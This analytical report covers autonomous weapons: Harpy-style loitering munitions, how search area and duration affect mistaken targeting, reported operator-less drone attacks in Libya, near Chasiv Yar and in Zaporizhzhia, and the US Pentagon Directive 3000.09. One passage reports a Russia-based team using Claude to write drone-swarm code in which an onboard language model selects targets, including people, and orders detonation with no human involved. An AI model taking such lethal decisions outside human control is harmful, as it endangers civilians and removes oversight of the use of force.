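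Calling a weapon a loitering munition does not establish whether a human approves each strike either. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* cites a definition by Scharre under which every loitering munition is fully autonomous, but most people no longer use the term that way. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the report that accompanies Watts and Bode's catalogue, distinguishes Harpy from the many loitering munitions whose human operators are responsible for releasing force. Mini Harpy can work with or without human approval of the strike, so an inspector could not tell from the model alone how its next user would operate it. The question has become more pressing for the United States, where Palladyne AI agreed in 2026 to work with IAI to make and market all three weapons for the military, according to OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce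 AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026).

### Four minutes or several hours

The American HARM missile also homes in on radar signals. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that, with a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres per hour and a range of 90 kilometres, it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. Someone therefore has to fire it at a particular radar, or it will probably run out of fuel without finding a target. In a New York Times article (Lipton, 2023), Scharre likens homing weapons to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect".

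Scharre and Horowitz give Harpy a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, so a full-range flight takes at least 2.7 hours. Watts and Bode list an endurance of nine hours. A lorry moving at 40 kilometres per hour covers 3 kilometres during HARM's flight, about 110 kilometres in 2.7 hours and 360 in nine. A commander's information about the target area can therefore be nearly current when a HARM arrives but badly out of date when a Harpy dives, even if both weapons recognise the signal equally well.

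The encapsulated torpedo mine, which releases a torpedo when a passing ship sets it off, searches a much smaller area than Harpy but can wait far longer. An ordinary sea mine explodes where it was laid, but the torpedo chases the ship, so the people who lay a torpedo mine know only the general area where it will explode. They also have to predict which ships will pass for as long as the mine stays active, and a ferry company may change its route in that time. Search area and waiting time determine how many different objects a weapon might encounter, and so how much the commander has delegated.

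### Operating limits

Armed forces already restrict most autonomous weapons quite heavily. In the background paper to its position on these weapons, the ICRC (2021) described the limits it had found in practice:

- **Targets.** Most autonomous weapons attack projectiles, aircraft, ships, radars or military vehicles. A narrow profile leaves less room for objects that only resemble the target.
- **Duration and area.** Most are in autonomous mode only for short periods, and many cannot move. The user then has fewer changes to anticipate.
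- **Situation.** Most operate where there are no civilians, or where the user keeps civilians out with barriers, warning signs and exclusion zones.
- **Supervision.** A human watches almost all of them in real time and can override or switch them off.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also calls for limits on the scale of use, which would include the number of attacks. A Harpy can attack only once because it destroys itself, but a force can launch many together over the same area. Limiting the number launched limits how many mistaken attacks can occur, but doesn't reduce the proportion of attacks that are mistaken.

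Harpy meets some of these limits and not others. Its target profile is narrow, and its route and fuel restrict where it can go. But it is mobile, it may search for hours, and nobody can put up barriers around a radar in enemy territory. In its autonomous mode, no supervisor approves the attack, so the user has to judge the situation before launch, for the entire area and duration of the search. Whether that can satisfy the legal duty to verify targets is a separate question.

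### How many similar objects are in the area

Suppose an area holds 10 real targets and 1,000 similar objects. The weapon recognises 90 percent of the targets and mistakes 1 percent of the other objects for targets. It will flag 9 real targets and 10 wrong ones, so a flagged object is a real target only 47 percent of the time. In general:

share of flagged objects that are real = hT / (hT + fN)

Here T is the number of real targets, h is the share of them the weapon recognises, N is the number of similar objects, and f is the share of those it mistakes for targets.

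If a commander confines the search to a part of the area with all 10 targets but only 200 similar objects, the weapon flags 9 real targets and 2 similar objects. The share of flagged objects that are real targets rises to 82 percent with the same software. To get the same share with 1,000 similar objects, engineers would have to cut the rate at which the weapon wrongly flags them from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Making the weapon recognise every real target would hardly help, since it would then flag 10 real targets and 10 similar objects. Operating limits can therefore matter as much as the classifier, and a commander can change them on the day of the attack.

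A smaller area is only better in this sense if it excludes a larger share of the similar objects than of the targets. A half-sized area with 5 targets and 500 similar objects still gives 47 percent, though the expected number of wrong flags falls from 10 to 5. To do better, the commander needs intelligence about where the targets are, but Harpy's selling point is that it works without such intelligence.

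These numbers are invented and are not estimates of Harpy's accuracy. The example assumes that error rates from testing hold in the field and that the weapon examines each object once, but a weapon that circles for hours may examine the same object many times. If it made ten passes with independent errors, it would flag about 96 of the 1,000 similar objects at least once, and the share of flagged objects that were real targets would drop from 47 to about 9 percent. In practice, some errors would repeat, because a lorry that looks like a launcher on the first pass probably looks like one on the second, so the share would fall somewhere between those two figures. Longer searches can therefore increase the danger even if nothing in the area moves.

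Flagging the wrong object also does not always lead to a civilian death. The object might be a decoy, in which case the attacker only wastes a munition. A human who checks each flag with a good camera and enough time may catch many of the errors before an attack.

### Decades of service

Scharre and Horowitz object that if rules would cover weapons that have been widely used for decades without significant concerns, they almost certainly miss what is new about future autonomy. CEPA, a policy institute that works on European security, makes a related argument in *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*. It classes mines and traditional homing munitions as automatic weapons, whose behaviour is deterministic and therefore predictable.

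The record does provide some evidence. An air-defence radar is military by its nature, it transmits a recognisable signal, and few civilian objects transmit anything similar. Both N and f in the formula are small. But most of the long and untroubled record comes from weapons such as shipboard guns, which defend a fixed place or a single vehicle for short periods while a crew watches. It provides little evidence about a weapon that searches enemy territory for hours.

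Harpy's own record is hard to assess. IAI's brochure advertises "over 40 years" of operational experience and unmatched success in combat, but doesn't list the number of launches, hits or mistakes. SIPRI dates the first loitering weapons to the late 1980s and early 1990s, so even the 40-year figure seems too high. The best-known early combat use of the Harpy family was in 2016, when Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. One hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven people, according to Armenia's defence ministry. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop's human-in-the-loop mode, so the strike isn't evidence for or against autonomous targeting.

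Armed forces have even less experience with autonomous weapons that hunt tanks over a wide area. The United States worked on one, LOCAAS, from 1990 to 2007 and then cancelled it. Cost and technical problems contributed, but SIPRI reports that the US Air Force was also reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. Germany and Britain cancelled similar projects. The record is clean partly because armed forces chose not to build the weapons most likely to spoil it.

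CEPA's argument about predictability is limited. A deterministic weapon always responds to the same signal in the same way, but its user does not know which signals it will receive. A landmine is about as deterministic as a weapon can be, and it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it.

The difficulty grows when the target profile is a vehicle. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes a loitering weapon whose software has been trained on images of Russian tanks and looks for them when it reaches an area. A tank is as military as a radar but doesn't emit a signal that identifies it, so the software has to distinguish it from tractors, lorries and wrecks, at odd angles and under camouflage. Manufacturers say this is possible for some targets. Kongsberg, a Norwegian company, builds a library of ship silhouettes and infrared models for its naval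 missile and puts the risk of hitting a civilian ship close to zero. Ships are a favourable case, however, because there are few other objects around them at sea. A pickup truck is harder even for perfect software, because it becomes a military objective through its use, for example when fighters load it with ammunition, and may look no different.

When a weapon targets people, everyone in the area may resemble the target. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines, though there have since been reports of drones that recognise targets by camera and attack without an operator. A person can also gain legal protection within seconds, by surrendering or being wounded. Even software that always recognised a man with a rifle would flag a farmer guarding sheep and a soldier about to put his rifle down.

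## Libya, Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia: three reported attacks without an operator

Harpy searches for a radio signal that few things other than air-defence radars emit. Small drones that search with a camera have reportedly attacked with no operator connected in three cases. The reported targets were retreating troops in Libya in 2020, Russian soldiers near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

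The evidence for the three reported attacks is very uneven. Nobody has identified a particular autonomous strike in Libya. The evidence for the Chasiv Yar attack is the account of a drone maker who was not there. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia includes three named victims, several recovered drones and a computer whose memory investigators could read, but it also has gaps.

### Libya, 2020

In 2019 Khalifa Haftar, a commander who controlled eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the internationally recognised government. Turkey supplied the government with drones, and in the spring of 2020 the government's forces drove Haftar's back. A panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya for the UN Security Council described the retreat in a March 2021 report (S/2021/229).

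The panel wrote that remotely piloted aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". If users operated them that way, they let the weapons select which vehicle or soldier to attack along the line of retreat.

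The panel did not claim that this was the first autonomous killing, although many people have cited the passage as if it did. It wrote "or" between the piloted aircraft and the autonomous weapons, so the piloted aircraft may have carried out every strike that killed someone. "Remotely engaged" also fits an operator at the controls better than a drone on its own. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do, and the panel did not give the date, place and victim of any Kargu-2 attack. It had little reason to look for these details, because its job was to find out who had shipped weapons to Libya in breach of the embargo, and the presence of a Kargu-2 was enough for that.

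STM, the drone's manufacturer, has advertised an autonomous mode, but its chief executive told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. It is still unknown whether anyone in Libya used the autonomous mode, what target profile it had, and whether it killed anybody.

### Chasiv Yar, about mid-2024

The attack near Chasiv Yar became public in June 2026, when New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, from a Ukrainian embassy press event in London. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relates his account that ten quadcopters went to the front in a "Terminator Mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked them. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Nobody could watch the video or call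 the drones back. Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication* adds that the drones flew three to five kilometres to a set section of the front before searching.

Humans therefore chose the section of front, the time and the number of drones. They delegated target selection and attack at launch, since nobody could reach the drones afterwards. The drones had to ignore trees and ruined houses, so their software must have contained some target profile, and Kokhanovskyy's statement that they would kill everything they saw cannot be literally true. Nobody has published that profile. If it covered both trucks and people on foot, it was much broader than Harpy's.

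The evidence that anyone died is indirect. People inferred from later flights by piloted drones that the ten quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Such flights can find a body, but on a heavily contested front they may not show which weapon killed the man. If one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, about seven others crashed, missed, struck something already hit, or hit something nobody counted.

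Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test, which he said a Ukrainian military unit carried out. His current company had no part in it, though he has first-hand information about the project, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. Kyiv has not confirmed the test (Small Wars Journal, 2026, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*). Some retellings are more definite than the original, which referred to "a couple of soldiers". An earlier Small Wars Journal article wrote of two Russian soldiers, and an opinion piece by the legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), of "at least two combatants".

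Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, and he thinks Ukraine should relax its rules on autonomous targeting. But if he had shaped the story to sell drones, he would probably have made it more impressive. He described a modest result from ten drones and said that "we never implemented it more widely". The flight seems likely to have happened, but the deaths are less certain, and outsiders can do little to check them without the unit's records.

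Ukraine prohibits fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of a drone's flight, though officials at the London event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Ukraine also supports UN resolutions that emphasise the human role in the use of force. It is unclear whether the prohibition applied in 2024, and therefore whether the unit broke it.

One academic who commented on the story inferred that, because nobody repeated the test, it must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. That is possible, but the army may equally have stopped because of the law, the cost, or the danger to its own soldiers from drones that attack whatever they find.

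### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

In Zaporizhzhia the operators left much less to the machine. The New York Times published the main investigation on 24 August 2026, relying on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The weapon was a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone that looks like a model aeroplane. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent it towards a specific petrol station. Its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, was to choose what to hit there near the end of the flight.

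Before it got that far, the drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded close to people who had taken shelter below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report, says the remains of the drone killed them after the crash, while the other accounts attribute the deaths to the explosion.

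If the reports are right, the operators chose a place, a time and a kind of object, and left the machine to find the particular tank. As with the Brimstone missile searching a kill box, it is debatable who chose the target. By Scharre and Horowitz's reasoning, the Russian operators selected the petrol station, and the drone would have selected only which part of it to hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably say that the weapon chose the target.

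How much the operators delegated depends on what the software would have done away from the station, which nobody has reported. Restaurants and private houses can have propane tanks too, so a drone that strayed and could attack any matching object would have had possible targets across a large part of the city. If its code confined the search to the station, it had perhaps a few.

The operators' most important choice was to send an experimental drone at a petrol station in a city, which put people there at risk whichever object the software later picked. Castellanos-Jankiewicz leaves out this choice when writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

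### What the wreckage can prove

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the Ukrainian findings. Most of them show that no human was steering the drones. This doesn't establish that the drones chose their own targets, since a weapon can fly to stored coordinates without a pilot, as a cruise missile does.

| Reported finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for a link to an operator | Nobody piloted the drone | It may have flown to a fixed point |
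| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was watching their video by radio | The same |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could process images on board | It may have used them only to navigate |
| Stored images of the terrain | It could find its way by comparing the ground with pictures | How it was to choose a target |
| Readable code listing types of object | Its developers meant it to recognise and attack those objects | Whether it had recognised one before the crash |

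Only the code directly concerns target selection. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, it contains templates of the targets, including propane tanks. Investigators could read the code because the module was unencrypted.

The claims about the hardware have better independent support than those about the code. Ukrainian officials showed the Times reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. From the photographs, Nvidia confirmed that the modules were its Jetson Orin, a civilian product for robots and computer vision that costs a few hundred dollars. The company denied selling it in Russia but said that resellers offer it widely. The module can run navigation software as well as target-recognition software, so Nvidia's confirmation does not show that the drones used target recognition.

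Ukrainians had also found a similar Molniya before the July attack, with a camera and a computer but no antenna. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports on such a find by Serhii Beskrestnov, a specialist in radio technology. Some of the drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, so explosions probably don't account for all the missing antennas.

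The investigators are Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia has begun using weapons that attack without an operator and that Western chips still reach Russian weapons. This doesn't prove the findings wrong, and Ukraine took some risk by letting reporters handle the modules. But the account of what the code does comes from Ukrainian experts, and readers have to take it on trust until someone outside the war examines a copy of the memory.

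The Times article also does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Accounts of the article differ slightly on which computer the experts read. Meduza attributes the unencrypted module to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware refers to modules from "this attack" and from intact test drones, which could mean any of the roughly six aircraft that flew together. The Insider says that experts found the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The fatal drone very probably had the same equipment as the others in its group, but that is an inference from those other drones.

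Even a perfect copy of the fatal drone's code would show what the drone was built to do, but might not show what it did. Investigators would need a log or saved images from its last seconds to establish that it had selected a tank, and the published findings mention neither. Tom's Hardware nonetheless writes that the drone missed "its chosen target", and The Insider writes that it selected a target during the final stretch. That may be true, but the drone may also have hit the wall while still searching for the station.

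Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a broader belief among experts that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The broader claim cannot be literally true, because landmines also explode without a human in the loop.

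Based on the evidence so far, Russia almost certainly launches Molniyas that no one can steer or recall. Some of them probably carry software for choosing a target. It is unknown whether the drone of 6 July had chosen one.

Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave little evidence behind, such as operator logs or video. Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further and calls it impossible to verify what a jammed drone detected or targeted. Zaporizhzhia is a partial counterexample, because the Ukrainians learned a good deal from drones that had transmitted no data. They may now know more about the attack than the Russian crew, who had no video. But they were lucky that some drones failed to explode and that the modules were unencrypted, and Russia can easily encrypt them in future.

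### The choice of target and the crash

The drone, which the reports call fully autonomous, crashed into an apartment building because it failed to fly over or around it. Nobody has suggested that it mistook the building or a person for a propane tank, so the deaths don't appear to have resulted from its choice of target.

The important loss was the human's ability to steer the aircraft and stop the attack. Without the target software, the same aircraft with the same navigation would probably have hit the same wall while flying to a fixed aim point that an operator had marked on a photograph before launch. A pilot with a working video link might well have changed the outcome, because the pilot could have seen the building and climbed, or given up the attack.

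The choice of target could have caused the crash if the software had already recognised a tank, turned straight towards it and hit a building that the programmed route avoided. Investigators could test this by comparing the planned route with the point of impact, but the published accounts do not include the route.

The direct cause of the deaths was thus most likely a navigation failure, in an attack that humans had ordered on a place where civilians were likely to be. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether machines can recognise targets reliably. It is better evidence of a less discussed danger, which is that an operator who gives up the link can no longer make any corrections, including those unrelated to the choice of target.

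The software was reportedly searching for tanks of fuel gas, and people were sheltering nearby. If the drone had steered perfectly and identified the tank correctly, it might have killed more of them.

### Why jamming favours a drone that chooses

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. As the drone approaches a jammer near the target, the noise grows stronger and the pilot's signal grows weaker. When the drone descends, hills and buildings may block the signal altogether. The link therefore tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the pilot most needs it.

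The usual remedy is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the picture is still good, and software follows that part of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it. The pilot has already selected the target and delegates only the steering, as with the Zaunkönig torpedo, which steered using microphones. If the tracker slips from a lorry to the car beside it, the drone will hit something nobody chose, but that is a malfunction rather than a delegated choice. According to Meduza, this was the only use of machine vision in attacks that either side had adopted on a large scale before the recent experiments.

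The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* attributes the development of machine-vision drones to the problem of lost signals. Russia began using machine vision with its Lancet loitering munition in the second half of 2023. The institute assessed that these drones still depended on people to tell one target from another.

Locking on works only if the pilot can recognise the target before the link fails. Suppose a pilot can recognise a vehicle from 500 metres and the drone flies at 20 metres per second. If jamming cuts the link 300 metres from the vehicle, the pilot has 10 seconds to mark it, and the drone flies the last 15 seconds alone. If jamming cuts the link at 2 kilometres, the pilot loses the video 75 seconds before the vehicle would have become recognisable, so the pilot cannot lock on.

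Sending the drone to stored coordinates does not solve this if the target is moving. In the 100 seconds the drone takes to fly those 2 kilometres, a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres per hour covers about 1.1 kilometres. The army must then abandon the attack, find a link that survives the jamming, or let the drone search for the target itself. As jammers reach further, an army that first used software only to guide the last few seconds of flight has a reason to let it choose targets too.

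Jamming can explain why the Molniya carried terrain images, since it needed a way to navigate without radio signals. It is a weaker explanation for having the software pick the target, because a petrol station does not move and operators could have marked the tanks on an aerial photograph before launch. The reports do not give the reason. The operators may have lacked a good enough photograph, wanted software that would work at any petrol station without fresh planning for each, or been using the station to test a weapon meant for the front.

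Both armies also fly drones that unwind an optical fibre behind them. Radio jammers cannot interfere with the fibre, so the pilot keeps the video feed until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so it does not suit every mission, but it means that jamming alone does not force an army to give up human target selection.

Flying without a radio link would have advantages even if there were no jamming. Transmissions can reveal a crew's location, and a drone that emits no signals is harder to detect. A group of drones can also fly without a pilot for each aircraft.

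### A test in which both designs would look alike

Ukraine's defence ministry says a human still decides on each strike made with AI guidance. Its undated announcement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, reports that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of that year. Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets.

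For the test, seven companies each flew a drone 2 kilometres towards a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to detect and acquire the vehicle from at least 500 metres away and then hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six companies passed, and the ministry and its partner Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, recommended their products for purchase.

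Two hits in three attempts is a modest standard. If the attempts are independent and a drone hits with probability p, it passes with probability 3p² − 2p³. A drone that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits 70 percent of the time passes 78 percent of the time. Six passes out of seven suggest that most of the products hit more than half the time, but they don't establish how much more.

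The announcement describes a test of hitting a vehicle but mentions no civilian cars or decoys that the drone had to tell it apart from. That is a reasonable test if a pilot always marks the target. But with a single vehicle in view, a drone that locks onto a pilot's choice and a drone that picks the vehicle itself would perform identically. Both could use the same camera and steering, and the difference might be a software setting. Bode cites reports of Ukrainian munitions that strike without approval in the last stage of flight, which could also describe either kind of system.

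This ambiguity affects the official policy. Small Wars Journal describes Ukraine as prohibiting the use of AI during the final stage of interception. Read literally, that would forbid the guidance the ministry is buying. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in that stage, which fits Ukrainian practice better. That ban would allow software to steer towards a soldier whom a pilot had marked, and might also allow a machine to select a radar or an empty vehicle.

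### Tests in Crimea and Russian developers

Such a reading may be needed to reconcile the policy with what Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times in an interview of 31 July 2026. Fedorov was Ukraine's defence minister until President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him earlier that month. According to Meduza, he said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, and that these systems select targets independently. Nobody had reported deaths from these attacks by late August. If the systems attack only equipment, they may comply with a ban on targeting people, though a radar or a fuel truck often has a crew.

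Fedorov's statement is stronger evidence than Kokhanovskyy's in that a minister who has just left office is likely to know what the forces are testing, but weaker in that the accounts of it mention no particular strike. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports that, in the same interview, he described systems that attack independently as the next stage of military development and argued that leaving combat to robots and drones saves soldiers' lives. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reports that in September he announced a defence technology initiative, the "Army of Robots", that would replace people on the battlefield.

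NV cites a Pentagon official's estimate that Ukraine will produce 6 to 7 million small attack drones in 2026, or about 500,000 a month. If only one in a thousand selected its own target, there would be about 500 such attacks a month, and few would receive as much scrutiny as the one in Zaporizhzhia.

Ukraine says Russia tested autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. Russia may also have stolen drone technology. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, described a hacking operation that it linked to Russian state espionage. The hackers stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days figuring out how the system worked.

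The same September report describes a Russia-based team that used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. An onboard language model was to choose between attacking, observing and returning. It could select targets, including a class called "person", and order detonation, both without a human. The team trained its image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine and divided the targets into "enemy" and "friendly". Anthropic does not mention a civilian class, and if those were the only two labels, the software could not have recorded that someone was neither.

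Anthropic could see much more of the design than investigators usually get from wreckage, because the team had written and tested the code with Anthropic's product. It had much less evidence about whether the design had been used in combat. The team ran simulations and loaded low-level code onto real circuit boards, but the report does not describe a flight or connect the team with the Molniyas. Anthropic judged the members to be freelancers who mixed civilian and military work, and it could not verify their claims of funding from the defence ministry and other Russian state bodies.

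Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the team. By then Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had saved the software in the team's own files.

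## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States publishes its restrictions on autonomous targeting, whereas outsiders know Ukraine's mostly from press accounts, which disagree about what is forbidden. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets out who must approve a weapon that selects its own targets, what those officials must check, and how commanders may use the weapon afterwards. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

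Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, described the revision as the directive's first major update. The only earlier change, in 2017, corrected titles and references, as the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) records. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limit on autonomous weapons. It mainly turned a vague review process into one officials could follow.

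### What counts as selecting a target

The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

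A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. In a Brimstone salvo against one line of tanks, a human has therefore selected the targets, whereas an officer who orders an attack on any tank of a certain model in a valley has left the selection to the weapon.

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may look for possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon in, provided that the operator decides what to attack. Whether a missile is semi-autonomous depends partly on how its crew uses it. Homing missiles that find their target after launch qualify if the crew's tactics keep other objects out of the seeker's view as far as possible.

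The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It therefore excludes encapsulated torpedo mines, even though they select ships much as Harpy selects radars. It would apparently also exclude an American equivalent of Lavender, because a program that only recommends people to attack includes no weapon.

### Judgment without approval of each attack

The directive's central requirement is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let the people who use them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a human in the loop must approve each attack, although many people think it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate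 autonomously.

The directive determines which weapons need an extra review and, as Lawfare points out, does not ban any kind of weapon. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that campaigners and many people inside the Pentagon had misunderstood it. The campaigners suspected the Pentagon of stockpiling killer robots, while the insiders believed the policy prohibited them.

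The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 paper in which the government called "appropriate" a "flexible term". The appropriate level of human judgment may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and functions of the same weapon. The directive therefore does not fix the point of delegation, and officials decide it for each weapon.

A more definite requirement is that a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. This partly enforces operating limits, but a weapon can comply by ending the attack on its own, without human supervision.

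### Who approves, and on what evidence

Senior officials must twice approve most autonomous weapons that are not for defence. Two of the three reviewers are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third reviewer | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
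| Human judgment | The design allows for it in the planned use | Training, controls and procedures have demonstrated it |
| Risk of wrong attacks | The target-selection logic and plan of use account for risks to anything that is not a target | Someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and engineers can quickly reprogram it |
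| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

Formal development starts only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design review, so early research needs no senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones are also exempt, as long as they attack objects and not people. For bases and crewed platforms, this exemption covers only defense against attacks that leave too little time to respond or that could overwhelm defenses by their number. The last exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. All of these weapons still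 go through ordinary testing and legal review.

Phalanx fits the exemption for ship defence, and a Patriot battery protecting a base from ballistic missiles seems to fit the one for bases. However, Patriot's record in 2003 suggests that supervision may not be enough to protect friendly aircraft in the same airspace. A sentry gun that selected and shot people would need the review even if a guard supervised it.

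In cases of "urgent military need", any official who takes part in the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. A law for the 2026 financial year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. No waiver appears to be public.

It is also unclear how often weapons have gone through the senior review. In 2019 the Pentagon said it had not yet required the review for any weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Developers may have proposed nothing that needed it, or may have kept their designs semi-autonomous to avoid it. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

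### The same drone with two settings

Suppose a small attack drone has a camera, a computer and an explosive charge. In its first setting, the operator marks a lorry on the screen and the drone tracks the lorry and hits it, even if the radio link fails. The operator has selected the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous. The program office must document why the drone needs no senior review, and the drone then goes through the normal process for buying weapons.

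In the second setting, the operator marks a square kilometre on a map and the drone attacks the first military lorry it recognises there. The airframe, the camera and the charge are the same. But the operator has now specified only a class of target, military lorries, so the drone selects which one to attack. It therefore needs six approvals from four offices, three before formal development and three before fielding. Adding a video link and a stop button would make it operator-supervised but would not exempt it, because it would still be used for attack rather than defence.

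The Council on Foreign Relations likewise uses independent selection as the dividing line, and treats a loitering munition that waits to hit a target chosen by a person as exempt. But the line is hard to apply to an order such as "hit the lorries at the northern crossroads". If the operator has seen three lorries there, they are probably a specific target group. If the operator only expects lorries to be there, the drone will select them. The order and the software could be the same in both cases, with the difference being what the operator knew.

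The Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia is a similar case. Under the American definitions, it might be semi-autonomous if its software searched only one petrol station, because the fuel tanks there could count as a specific target group. It might be autonomous if it could attack matching tanks elsewhere.

The definitions also overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, but semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to attack only what an operator selects. A drone with software for both settings meets both definitions if the army intends to use only the semi-autonomous one. The directive's flow chart exempts weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use from senior review, so the drone needs that review only if the army also intends to use its autonomous setting.

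The rules also cover later software updates. Turning an existing weapon into an autonomous one requires the senior review. Combatant commanders, who lead US forces in a region or for a function, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon beyond its exemption without approval. The change is hard to notice because the hardware stays the same and a test against a single vehicle, as in the Ukrainian trials, would not reveal it.

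The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* similarly complains that many weapons already in service fit several of the definitions, depending on their mode. Its example is C-RAM, a defence against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. This overlap makes it hard to give each weapon a single permanent label, but it is less of a problem for the review, which can approve a weapon for particular uses.

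### The case for "appropriate" and the trouble with checking it

A rule that a human must approve every shot would make the Phalanx gun useless against a fast missile. Defenders of the flexible standard can argue that humans exercise judgment over such a weapon before it fires. Engineers decide which tracks count as threats, testers measure how often the gun misclassifies them, and a captain decides when to switch it to automatic. The Congressional Research Service describes the required judgment similarly, as human involvement in how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

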